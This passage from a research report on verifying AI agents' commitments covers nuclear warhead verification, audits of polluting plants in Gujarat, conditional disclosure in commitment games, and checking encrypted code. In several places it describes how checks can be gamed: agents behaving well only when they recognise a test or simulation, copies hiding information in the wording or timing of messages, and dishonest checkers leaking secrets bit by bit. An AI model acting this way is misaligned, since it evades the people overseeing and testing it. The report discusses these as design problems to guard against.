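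Suppose the test object is a dummy that adds 550 bubbles. With an honest preload the total is 1,150, nearly five standard deviations too high. A cheating host would therefore prepare a set preloaded with 450 bubbles for the dummy. But he has to hand over both sets before he knows which object each will be used on. Half the time the inspector puts the 450 set behind the real warhead, and the totals are 850 for the warhead and 1,150 for the dummy. According to slides by Glaser (2015), the inspector can be 50% confident after one round and 95% confident after five.

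The host's secrets are safe only if he is honest. If the objects are not the same, the counts differ from N and reveal something about the preloads. Glaser and colleagues regard this leak as a further deterrent to cheating.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the physics with real neutrons. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven detectors behind it. They preloaded the detectors for this pattern, then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, combining ten runs of each to reach an N of about 1,200. The identical pattern gave a flat result with the expected noise. The measurements clearly revealed a left-right swap, an added steel cube and a missing steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was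 harder to detect. Results that far from N would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of that size.

The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Each altered pattern was measured with detectors preloaded for the original, so it represents a cheating host whose preloads don't match his dummy. The case that the inspector's random choice would force such a mismatch rests on probability. Philippe and colleagues calculate the odds for ten objects, one of them the reference. A host who submits nine dummies with matching preloads escapes detection if the single honest set of preloads is assigned to the reference, a chance of one in ten. If a mismatch also goes undetected 10% of the time, his total chance of escaping is 19%.

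Other groups have built systems that use different physics. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes one that can tell isotopes apart. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host hides the object's signal by putting a secret filter in the beam with it. The inspector can then infer at most the combined mass of object and filter, which is an upper limit on the object's mass. Putting one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make that limit too loose to be useful.

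A review by researchers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is more sceptical about the whole approach. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, raise several problems:

- The protocol shows only that objects are alike. If the reference is not a real warhead, every object could pass and all of them could be empty containers. Someone has to guard the reference between inspections, and its authenticity has to come from outside the protocol.
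- Honest mistakes leak secrets. If the object sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the counts, and small errors can add up over many inspections. In the extreme case where the beam never switches on, the inspector would see the whole preload.
- Repetition is cheap for computers but not here. One measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and more than a few tens per object is probably out of the question.
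- The host may want to fail. A state might do so now and then as a threat, or to keep others guessing.

The first of these problems seems the most serious, because better engineering would not remove it. A similar problem arises in software. A hidden version of the copy program's check would show only that two programs match, so somebody would still have to establish that the reference program keeps its commitments.

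Marleau and colleagues do consider the inspector's late choice one of the most important parts of the proposal, and it works with any kind of detector. It gives the inspector a role in a measurement that the host otherwise controls, without showing her any data.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The problem was that each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The audits involved no secrets, and auditors used ordinary instruments to measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gas. They visited in three seasons of the year and reported to the plant and the regulator.

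*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable, although the safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

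Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
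- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, and the auditors did not know that this might happen. The table gives the results for all pollutants combined, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

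| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The false reports clustered just under the limit. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, 73% of the readings by plant-paid auditors were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks. The reform did not end the practice, since 39% of auditors' readings under the new system still fell in that range, compared with 14% of back-checks.

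Plant-paid auditors passed roughly 65% of the readings that really broke the limit, and auditors in the reformed system passed about 14%. These rates can be compared with the rate of false passes at which cooperation breaks down in the four-program game. If a Defector gets a false pass with probability f, it earns 5 against a Reciprocator with probability f and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 4f, which exceeds the honest payoff of 3 when f is above one half. A Defector would therefore beat the honest payoff under an inspector as lenient as the plant-paid auditors, averaging 3.6, but would average only about 1.6 under one like the reformed auditors. The comparison is rough because a pollution reading is very different from a verdict on software.

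The auditors' character does not explain the difference. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it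 was less than one and a half times the limit. The audits changed behaviour only where a bad report had consequences, and a failed verdict on an agent would presumably also need consequences to change behaviour.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without back-checks would just be extra income, and auditors who were back-checked but not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency. Pay for accuracy probably had its own effect, because reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, although that comparison is over time and not randomised.

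The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against benefits that Duflo and colleagues very tentatively put at $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors, in which case the back-checkers would need monitoring too. Under both systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the visit. An AI agent that recognises a test could similarly behave well for the test. Unannounced back-checks partly address both problems.

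### Leaks, rigged equipment and paid-for verdicts

A remedy for one of these failures does little for the others. Back-checks would not have caught Böttiger, because a second person opening the note would have found the same 1,000 talers. Preloaded detectors limit what an inspector can learn, but they would not stop an auditor paid by the plant from recording a false count. An inspector with no financial tie to the host can still be fooled by a device the host has rigged. Anyone who certifies an AI agent's commitments could fail in all three ways at once, by leaking the code, inspecting it with tools the agent's owner controls, and depending on that owner for the next contract.

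## Disclosing private information only to agents that have committed

A one-bit verdict is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players already know what every outcome is worth. In many negotiations, though, the right terms depend on something only one side knows, such as its strength or costs, so a verdict that the other side keeps its promises is not enough to determine the terms. The side with the private information has to disclose it, and the other side may then exploit that information.

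*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) proposes that each agent commit to disclosing its private information only to agents that have committed not to misuse it. This remedy needs no inspector. The final version appeared a year later as *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

### Two countries and a weak point

Game theorists model private information with a *Bayesian game*. Chance assigns each player a type, with probabilities that everyone knows. Each player learns only its own type, and its strategy specifies a move for every type it might have. The players are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no type of any player could do better on average by changing only its own move.

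DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example adapts a model of war by the political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Two countries claim a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and fighting causes losses for both countries. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and country 1 does not know which.

Here is the example with invented numbers. A strong country 2 wins a war 60% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. War costs each side 0.1, and country 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that country 2 is strong. By fighting, country 2 can expect 0.5 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 has two sensible options:

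- It can offer 0.5. Country 2 always accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.5.
- It can offer 0.2. A weak country 2 accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.8. A strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The average is 0.75.

Country 1 makes the low offer, and war breaks out whenever country 2 is strong. In general, country 1 makes the low offer if the probability that country 2 is strong is below (p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂), where p_S and p_W are country 2's chances of winning with a strong and a weak army, and c₁ and c₂ are the two countries' costs of war. With these numbers the threshold is 60%.

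War destroys value worth 0.2, so both countries could gain by avoiding it if a strong country 2 could prove its strength. But country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would see where. A sneak attack on the weak point gains country 1 0.05 and costs country 2 0.1, but country 1 loses 0.1 if it attacks the wrong place, so it won't attack on a guess.

If a strong country 2 lets the inspectors in anyway, country 1 raises its offer to 0.5, just enough to prevent war, and then attacks the weak point. Country 2 ends up with 0.4, when it could have had 0.5 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting. Even without the attack, disclosure would gain it nothing, because once country 1 knows its strength, it offers no more than country 2 could get from war. So country 2 discloses nothing, and the two fight a war that both would be better off avoiding.

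### Commitment devices

In a *commitment game*, each player learns its type and then submits a device that will act for it. A device consists of two functions:

- The *response function* determines the player's move.
- The *disclosure function* determines, separately for each of the other players, whether that player learns the type.

Both functions take the other players' devices as input. The response function also takes a shared random signal, so that players can agree on something like a coin toss. Neither function takes the other players' decisions as input, because that would be circular if every player's functions did so. A player who does not want to commit can submit a device that ignores all the others.

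The model assumes that disclosure is verifiable, meaning that a player can withhold its type but can't lie about it.

In the war example, country 2's device could disclose everything to country 1 if country 1's device commits to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to not attacking the weak point. Country 2's device would accept that offer and reject every offer from a device without these commitments. The table compares this with the alternatives, listing country 1's payoff first. The last column gives country 1's average payoff over the two types.

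| | Country 2 is strong | Country 2 is weak | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.3, 0.5 (war) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 0.55, 0.4 | 0.85, 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Conditional disclosure, share equal to chance of winning | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Conditional disclosure, share equal to value of war | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.77 |

Conditional disclosure prevents war in the last two rows. With these numbers, DiGiovanni and Clifton's settlement, in the third row, leaves country 1 worse off on average than if nobody had devices, because country 1 gives a weak country 2 more than necessary. It is still an equilibrium because if country 1 submitted a different device, country 2 would reject every offer, and constant war would give country 1 only 0.57.

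The fourth row is also an equilibrium, in which country 1 gets the whole gain from avoiding war. The devices make peace possible but do not determine who benefits, and two agents that aim at different settlements would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would have to coordinate on a target, or be flexible about it.

### The folk theorem

The general result is a *folk theorem*, the usual name for theorems that describe every outcome the players can sustain in equilibrium. According to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the equilibrium payoffs of a commitment game are exactly those that meet two conditions:

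- They are *feasible*, which means that some joint plan, possibly using the shared random signal, produces them.
- They are *interim individually rational*. Each type of each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it while it remained ignorant of their types.

With the invented numbers, the second condition sets a minimum payoff of 0.57 for country 1 and 0.45 for a strong country 2. Country 2's minimum is below the 0.5 it can get from war because country 1 could also punish it by attacking one of the two places at random, which would lower country 2's payoff by 0.05 on average.

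The proof that any such payoffs are possible starts with a plan that produces them and gives every player a device to carry it out. The device discloses its player's type to another player only if that player has submitted the agreed device. If everyone has, it plays its player's part of the plan, which may depend on everybody's type. If exactly one player has submitted something else, it joins the others in punishing that player.

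If all the players submit the agreed device, they learn each other's types and can carry out the plan. If one player deviates, the others still disclose their types to each other, so they can coordinate the punishment, but the deviator learns nothing. The deviator then gets at most its floor, and the plan gives it at least that much, so it gains nothing by deviating.

Conversely, no equilibrium can leave a player below its floor, because that player could instead submit a device that ignores the others and plays its best move.

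The theorem covers every efficient outcome above the floors. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, given everyone's actual type. Earlier results covered fewer outcomes. In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem for devices that cannot disclose anything verifiably. With these devices, players can only claim to have a type, so the payoffs must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by lying about its type.

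This rules out both peaceful settlements in the table, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. To keep the peace without verification, country 1 would have to give both types the same share. The strong type needs at least 0.45, which leaves country 1 at most 0.55, below its floor of 0.57. So devices like Forges's cannot eliminate war here. They could eliminate it if country 1 thought country 2 was more likely to be strong. At a probability of 40%, country 1's floor falls to 0.48, and it would be willing to give both types 0.45.

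A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite describes the same conflict in trade. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, under broad conditions no arrangement can ensure that they trade whenever both would gain, because each has a reason to misstate its valuation. With verifiable conditional disclosure, a buyer who would pay up to 900 and a seller who would accept 600 could disclose these limits to each other and trade at 750.

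The devices in a 2012 paper by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes can disclose types and punish players who do not disclose, but they disclose to everyone, whatever the other side has committed to. Country 1 could submit a device that promises nothing, learn where country 2's weak point is and attack it, getting 0.62 from constant war instead of 0.57. Because punishment would hurt country 1 less, settlements that give it between 0.57 and 0.62 would no longer be equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by withholding information from the player who is being punished.

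### When partial disclosure is enough

Country 2 needs conditions only because it can't show its strength without showing its weak point. If it had no weak point, a strong country 2 would prove its strength, and country 1 would conclude that a country 2 that proves nothing is weak. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, would bring peace without any devices.

The same would happen if country 2 could show its strength while hiding the location of its weak point. Country 1 would offer 0.5 to a country that proved its strength and 0.2 to any other, and no war would follow. An inspector could make this possible by touring country 2 and reporting only whether its army is strong. A verdict can therefore replace conditional disclosure if someone can separate the relevant fact from the information that would be harmful to disclose. Conditional disclosure is useful mainly when nobody can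 separate them. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention agents whose neural networks have no cleanly separated parts, so that disclosing anything means disclosing everything.

They also show that partial disclosure is sometimes not enough. For it to be enough, once players have disclosed what they want to, the remaining secrets must be ones that nobody would gain by lying about. This condition holds for the location of the weak point in the war example, but it fails in two other examples.

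In the first, a village lives at the foot of a mountain, and its warriors camp somewhere on the slopes. The higher they camp, the stronger they are. An opponent proposes a division of some land and sends paratroopers if the village refuses. The paratroopers want to land near the warriors, and the village wants them to land far from its homes. The village may disclose as much about the camp as it likes.

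If the warriors are high up, the village discloses this, because it proves their strength and keeps the landing far away. If their position is below about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, the village discloses nothing, because the opponent would land further away by guessing than by knowing the truth. The opponent demands all the land from any village that discloses nothing, and the two sides fight. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's war costs, this happens for about 62% of the possible positions. In many of these cases both sides would do better with a settlement, but it would give more to a village with stronger warriors, so villages with weaker ones would lie.

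The second example is an auction between two firms in which the loser also pays its bid, as when companies lobby for the same contract. Each firm knows only its own valuation of the prize, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and each bids half the square of its valuation. Firms with valuations of 0.8 and 0.6 would bid 0.32 and 0.18, so the winner would gain 0.48 and the loser would lose 0.18. On average, the two bids add up to 1/3, which is half the winner's average valuation.

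With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation could bid 0.01 and the other could bid nothing, for payoffs of 0.79 and 0. Without verification this plan would fail, because the other firm would overstate its valuation. The firms could still commit to bid nothing and let a coin toss decide, which gives neither a reason to lie. But the firm with the lower valuation would then win half the time, and the firms' combined payoff would average a half, compared with nearly two thirds when they disclose.

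### A program that implements the devices

The devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact devices named in the agreement, so they are as brittle as the copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that responds to what the other programs would do. They based it on Oesterheld's simulating program and kept its small probability ε of cooperating unconditionally. In the new program, "cooperating" means disclosing the agent's type and playing its part of the agreed plan.

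Other programs can call this program to get either its move or its disclosure decision. Each call can trigger further calls one level deeper. All calls at level L share a random number U_L between 0 and 1, and they can also read the next level's number, U_{L+1}.

When another program calls it for a move, the program does the following:

1. It calls the other programs to find out whether they disclose their types, and punishes if any of them does not.
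2. If they all disclose and U_L is below ε, it plays its part of the plan without further checks.
3. Otherwise it calls them again to find out their moves. It plays its part if they all play theirs, and punishes if not.

The one exception is when U_{L+1} is below ε. The program then runs cut-down versions of the other programs' disclosure decisions, which stop as soon as they try to call anything else. If all of these versions disclose, the program plays its part, and otherwise it punishes.

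When another program calls it for a disclosure decision, the steps are:

1. If U_L is below ε, it discloses to everyone.
2. Otherwise it calls the other programs for both their disclosure decisions and their moves. If they all disclose and play their parts, it discloses to everyone.
3. If not, it discloses only to players who disclose to it and who are punishing too, or to any player who discloses to it if U_{L+1} is below ε.

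The last step allows the punishers to learn each other's types while usually keeping the deviator in the dark.

The shared random numbers are essential. With two players, a disclosure call can trigger two more, so the number of calls can double at each level. If each call drew its own random number, every branch would have to stop independently. Cooper and colleagues analyzed a simpler program that starts two simulations whenever it does not stop immediately. For ε below one half, the probability that it ever finishes is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% at ε = 0.01.

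With shared numbers, all the calls at a level stop together as soon as U_L and U_{L+1} are both below ε, however many calls there are, and this is certain to happen eventually. At that level every copy of the program discloses its type and plays its part. The copies one level up then find that everyone cooperates and do the same, and so on back to the real game. If all the players submit this program, they always carry out the plan.

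No program can detect which level it is running on. A program that could detect a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game, much like a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### How much a cheat can gain

The program's small chance of unconditional cooperation gives a cheat an opening. If the first two random numbers are both at least ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)², the other players punish any deviation from the plan. Otherwise the cheat might get away with it, and could get at most ū, the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a player can gain no more by deviating than

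δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1).

At ε = 0.01, the possible gain is about 0.02ū. A smaller ε reduces this gain but makes the simulations longer, because two consecutive random numbers have to fall below ε, which takes (1 + ε)/ε² levels on average.

| ε | Maximum gain from deviating | Average number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.235ū | 110 |
| 0.05 | 0.108ū | 420 |
| 0.01 | 0.020ū | 10,100 |

Oesterheld's original program needed 19 simulations on average at ε = 0.05. The new program could probably store and reuse answers, because calls of the same kind to the same program at the same level always have the same answer. Even so, ten thousand levels would take a lot of computation if each call meant running a large neural network.

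The bound is also pessimistic. In the war example, country 1 would lose by deviating from the settlement that gives it an average of 0.77. It would get at most 1.05 (the whole territory plus a successful attack) about 2% of the time and 0.57 otherwise, or about 0.58 on average. Deviating can be profitable only if the plan leaves some player very close to its floor.

The risk to secrecy may be more serious. With probability ε, the program discloses its type to everyone, including a player it is about to punish. A secret such as a weak point or a price limit often stays the same from one encounter to the next, and an adversary can come back. If ε is 1%, the chance that the secret has come out after 100 encounters is about 63%. DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse only a single game, so their bound does not cover repeated encounters.

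### The code contains the secret

The program works only if the other players have its code. But if the code contains the agent's type, such as a buyer's limit of 900, they can read it there regardless of the disclosure function. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* acknowledges this problem and the problem of binding.

As one remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest building agents in separate modules and showing the strategy module while hiding the one with the private data. This would suit the buyer, whose limit could be stored in a separate file. It works less well with simulation, because if a buyer's moves depend on its limit, a seller who runs the strategy module without the limit will not find out what the buyer would do. It also doesn't help with an agent whose strategy and knowledge are mixed together in the weights of one neural network.

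The separated data may also be false. The model assumes that players cannot disclose a false type. This is reasonable for an army that inspectors can count, but a buyer's owner can write any price limit into the file. Reading the file would show the most that the agent will pay, not what the purchase is worth to the owner, and an owner who expects to disclose the limit has a reason to write a lower one. Conditional disclosure therefore works best for facts that someone can check independently of the agent.

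### Sealed boxes and spur safes

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's other remedy, each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what the commitment devices prescribe and report only the resulting moves and disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

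The box makes no strategic decisions, and DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that it is not a mediator. Each agent relies on a copy of itself to read the other side's code. Unlike an auditor hired by the other side, this copy has the same interests as the agent it reports to, and it can understand whatever the original could. The agents still have to trust the box to keep both their secrets and release only what the devices allow.

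Hanson (2016) describes an earlier version of this idea, which the paper does not cite, in *The Age of Em*. The book imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains. Ems do much of their work through "spurs", copies that carry out a short task and then end or retire. Two ems who cannot share what they know can each put a spur into a "safe" that returns only one bit. This lets one em show the other that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know."

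Hanson suggests other uses for giving copies full access while limiting what they can report. Police spurs could search private records and report only violations of the law, and rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens. For a contract, each copy could answer only "sign", "don't sign" or "maybe".

The safe limits how much information comes out, which is easy to enforce because it only has to count bits, but it doesn't limit which information comes out. A seller's spur could use its bit to report whether the buyer's limit is above 500, and ten sessions with a different question each time would be enough to find any limit between 1 and 1,000. DiGiovanni and Clifton's box limits which information comes out, but it has to recognise forbidden information, and a copy could hide a number in the wording or timing of a harmless-looking message. A careful design would limit both, by allowing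 only a few fixed answers to a question set in advance.

Each agent also needs to know that the report came from its own copy. The copy could sign the report with a secret key, but the key would then be in the box, where whoever controls the box could use it to forge the signature. So the agents must rely on the box both to keep secrets and to produce genuine reports.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point to two existing technologies that might help. One is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result while each keeps its own input secret. The other is smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a blockchain) designed to protect privacy. A third candidate is the enclave. *NDAI* (2025) describes agents that bargain inside one over confidential information, which nobody can use outside it unless both sides agree.

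### How far the model is from practice

DiGiovanni and Clifton present the model as an ideal standard and say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires. Two agents trained by different developers may not be able to read each other's commitments, which could be encoded in millions of network parameters, unless the developers have coordinated beforehand. It is also not known how to build the program with machine learning. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that learned strategies could replace its parts that make fixed decisions, and they cite a 2021 paper by Adrian Hutter that takes this approach with programs like Oesterheld's.

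Few later papers seem to build directly on the model. The closest is the December 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which solves the problem of endless simulations in a similar way. Its programs need only a shared list of random numbers, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton need a device that tracks how deeply the programs are simulating each other. Each program reads down the list until it finds a number below ε, and simulates the others on shortened versions of the list, so every simulation has less to do than the program that started it. At ε = 0.01, a program simulates 99 earlier steps on average, far fewer than the 10,100 levels above.

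Unlike DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs, Cooper and colleagues' do not need to observe each other's probabilities directly, and they can also follow a wider range of strategies. But all the players in Cooper and colleagues' games know all the payoffs, so the programs have no types to disclose. Duclaux and colleagues' 2026 work on transparency, described earlier, limits what programs learn about each other, but it also studies a game with known payoffs. An obvious next step would be to add private information to Cooper and colleagues' design, which would then also have to keep that information out of the code that the other players run.

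## Checking source code while it stays encrypted

Hanson's safe and DiGiovanni and Clifton's box both depend on a sealed environment that the agents must trust with their code and signing keys. The 2017 argument about capitulation thresholds ended with a protocol that needs no such environment. Agent A wants to show agent B that its code is trustworthy, and B checks the code without being able to read it.

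### The protocol

The protocol uses *fully* homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data. It also uses digital signatures. Only the holder of B's secret key can sign a message as B, but anyone can check the signature with B's public key. The two agents exchange three messages:

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to B. B gets a file that it cannot read, although the file's size shows roughly how long the code is.
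2. B runs a checker on the encrypted file. The checker outputs 1 if the code is trustworthy and 0 if not, and signs this output with B's secret key. The result is still encrypted under A's key, so B cannot read it and sends it to A.
3. A decrypts the result and should find one bit and a signature. If it finds anything else, such as a piece of its own code, it stops. Otherwise it returns the bit and the signature to B, which checks the signature and accepts the verdict.

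Without the signature, A could decrypt a 0 and report a 1. The signature should also cover a fresh session number so that A can't reuse a pass it earned with a different program.

Neither side needs a third party, because A's key keeps B from reading the code and B's key keeps A from changing the verdict. B's signing key never leaves B's own machine, unlike in a sealed box.

B needs "circuit-private" homomorphic encryption. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), only this kind hides the processing algorithm from the data's owner. B's checker contains B's signing key, so with a standard scheme A might learn something about that key from the result.

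### One bit of B's choosing

A can check that the answer is a single bit, but not which question B asked. B could replace the trustworthiness test with "would this agent give in to the threat I have in mind?" and A would decrypt the answer for it. The proposal's author acknowledged in a footnote that B can extract any one bit it likes, and a commenter described how B could use this for blackmail. The author replied that A should ideally be able to confirm which program B had run, but could not think of a way to do this that would satisfy both sides.

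A blackmailer with only one threat to make needs only one bit, because it can choose to make the threat only if the answer is yes. It gives up the chance to learn whether A is trustworthy, but it probably doesn't care.

With more sessions, B can find the threshold itself, just as a seller could use a spur to find a buyer's price limit. In an example original to this report, A's threshold is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, from 0 to 1,023. B first asks whether the threshold is at least 512, and each later question splits the remaining values in half.

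| Sessions | Values still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 512 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

Twenty sessions would be enough to find a threshold with a million possible values. Running the same honest checker ten times reveals no more than running it once, because the answer is the same each time. Limiting each partner to one session would not protect A, because ten agents could each ask for one binary digit of the threshold and pool their answers.

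B may be able to recover a whole program in far fewer sessions than its size suggests. A one-megabyte file has about eight million bits, but to let B compute on encrypted data, A must also send B some auxiliary keys. In TFHE, a widely used scheme, one of these is an encrypted copy of a secret key, as *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains. B's checker could in principle output that key one bit per session. The key typically has several hundred bits, so after several hundred sessions B could decrypt the code it already holds. A can prevent this by using new keys in every session, because B can't combine single bits of different keys to recover any of them, but new keys don't protect the threshold.

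The signature can also leak information, and far more than one bit of it. Many common signature schemes include a random number chosen by the signer, who can later recover it from the signature. A dishonest checker could use A's price limit in place of the random number. B would then get up to 32 bytes of A's secrets, while A would see only one bit and a valid signature.

A small change, not part of the 2017 proposal, closes this leak. B picks two long random strings, one for "pass" and one for "fail", and sends A a one-way fingerprint of each. The checker outputs one of the strings instead of a signed bit, and A checks that it matches one of the fingerprints before returning it. A cannot work out the other string, so it still can't change the verdict. If A returns a string, B gets only one bit, although B still chooses the question it answers.

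### Whether it is a zero-knowledge proof

The proposal tentatively describes the protocol as a zero-knowledge proof, for two reasons. B cannot repeat the demonstration for somebody else without A's key, and a record of the messages would not convince an outsider, because A and B could have produced it together.

Both points are correct, but they show only that B cannot pass the proof on. A proof is usually called zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything it saw on its own, knowing only that the statement is true, because then it has learned nothing else. This must also hold for verifiers that don't follow the protocol.

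The protocol passes this test if B runs the agreed checker, because B could have made up the first and last messages itself. The first could be encrypted gibberish, which nobody without the key can tell from encrypted code. The last is a verdict B already expects, with a signature B can make. If B runs a different check instead, the last message contains an answer B could not have made up. The protocol is therefore zero-knowledge only towards an honest B, and A cannot tell whether B is honest.

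The protocol also provides no binding, because the author set aside the separate problem of showing that A really runs the file it sent.

### Two repairs

The two sides could agree on the checker's text in advance, and B could then send a proof that the encrypted result came from running that checker on A's file. A would verify the proof before decrypting anything, which would also stop B from asking for bits of the key. The proof would have to be zero-knowledge so that it doesn't reveal B's signing key.

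Homomorphic encryption does not by itself prove that the server computed the result correctly. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system for running neural networks on encrypted queries, assumes that the server follows the rules and leaves wrong results out of scope. Such proofs exist but are very slow to produce. *Northstar* (2026) reports that a general-purpose method took nearly half an hour to prove one *bootstrapping* step, which removes the noise that builds up in encrypted data. One faster method cannot handle bootstrapping, and another is efficient only on some measures. The survey *Open, Application-Driven FHE for Ethereum* describes the available proof systems as immature.

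As a rough example, suppose a checker needs a million logic gates, each with one bootstrapping step. At one millisecond per gate, running the checker would take about 17 minutes. Proving the bootstrapping steps one after another, at half an hour each, would take about 57 years.

A hardware enclave could instead attest which checker B ran. A's code stays encrypted throughout, so attacks that steal data from the enclave would not expose it. But A would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the protocol was appealing because it avoided that kind of trust.

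The other repair is for A to run the agreed checker on its own unencrypted code and send B a zero-knowledge proof of the result. B then does no computation on the code, so it can't secretly check for anything else. B learns the agreed bit under either repair, but if B does the checking, it also keeps an encrypted copy of the code, which it could read if A's key leaked or someone broke the encryption. If A proves the property itself, B gets only a proof and perhaps a cryptographic commitment to the code. This probably also takes less computation, because nobody has to run the checker on encrypted data.

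Both repairs require A to know the checker, a drawback the original protocol avoids. An owner who knows the test can write a program that only just passes, just as a host who knows the plutonium threshold knows which fake warheads will pass. B could reveal the form of the test and hide only the test situations, but then it could choose situations that probe A's threshold, and hiding more of the test would let it steal more information.

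### The cost of computing on encrypted data

The 2017 proposal called the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption prohibitive and expressed hope that it would fall. It has fallen a lot but is still very high for ordinary programs. Jeremy Kun's *FHE overview* (2024) reports that a modern implementation takes about a millisecond per logic gate without special hardware, which makes an encrypted program at least a million times slower than the unencrypted version. Zama's *Bootstrapping TFHE ciphertexts in less than one millisecond*, the company's account of its own product, reports that a bootstrapping step on a four-bit value takes less than one millisecond on a graphics processor.

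Arithmetic and comparisons are hard to combine under homomorphic encryption. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) cites up to 30 seconds for TFHE to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Other schemes multiply quickly but are poor at comparisons. Switching between the two kinds takes 43.8 seconds for 6-bit inputs and 162.7 seconds for 8-bit inputs. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, even with hardware acceleration, homomorphic encryption is practical only for programs that run in a few milliseconds unencrypted.

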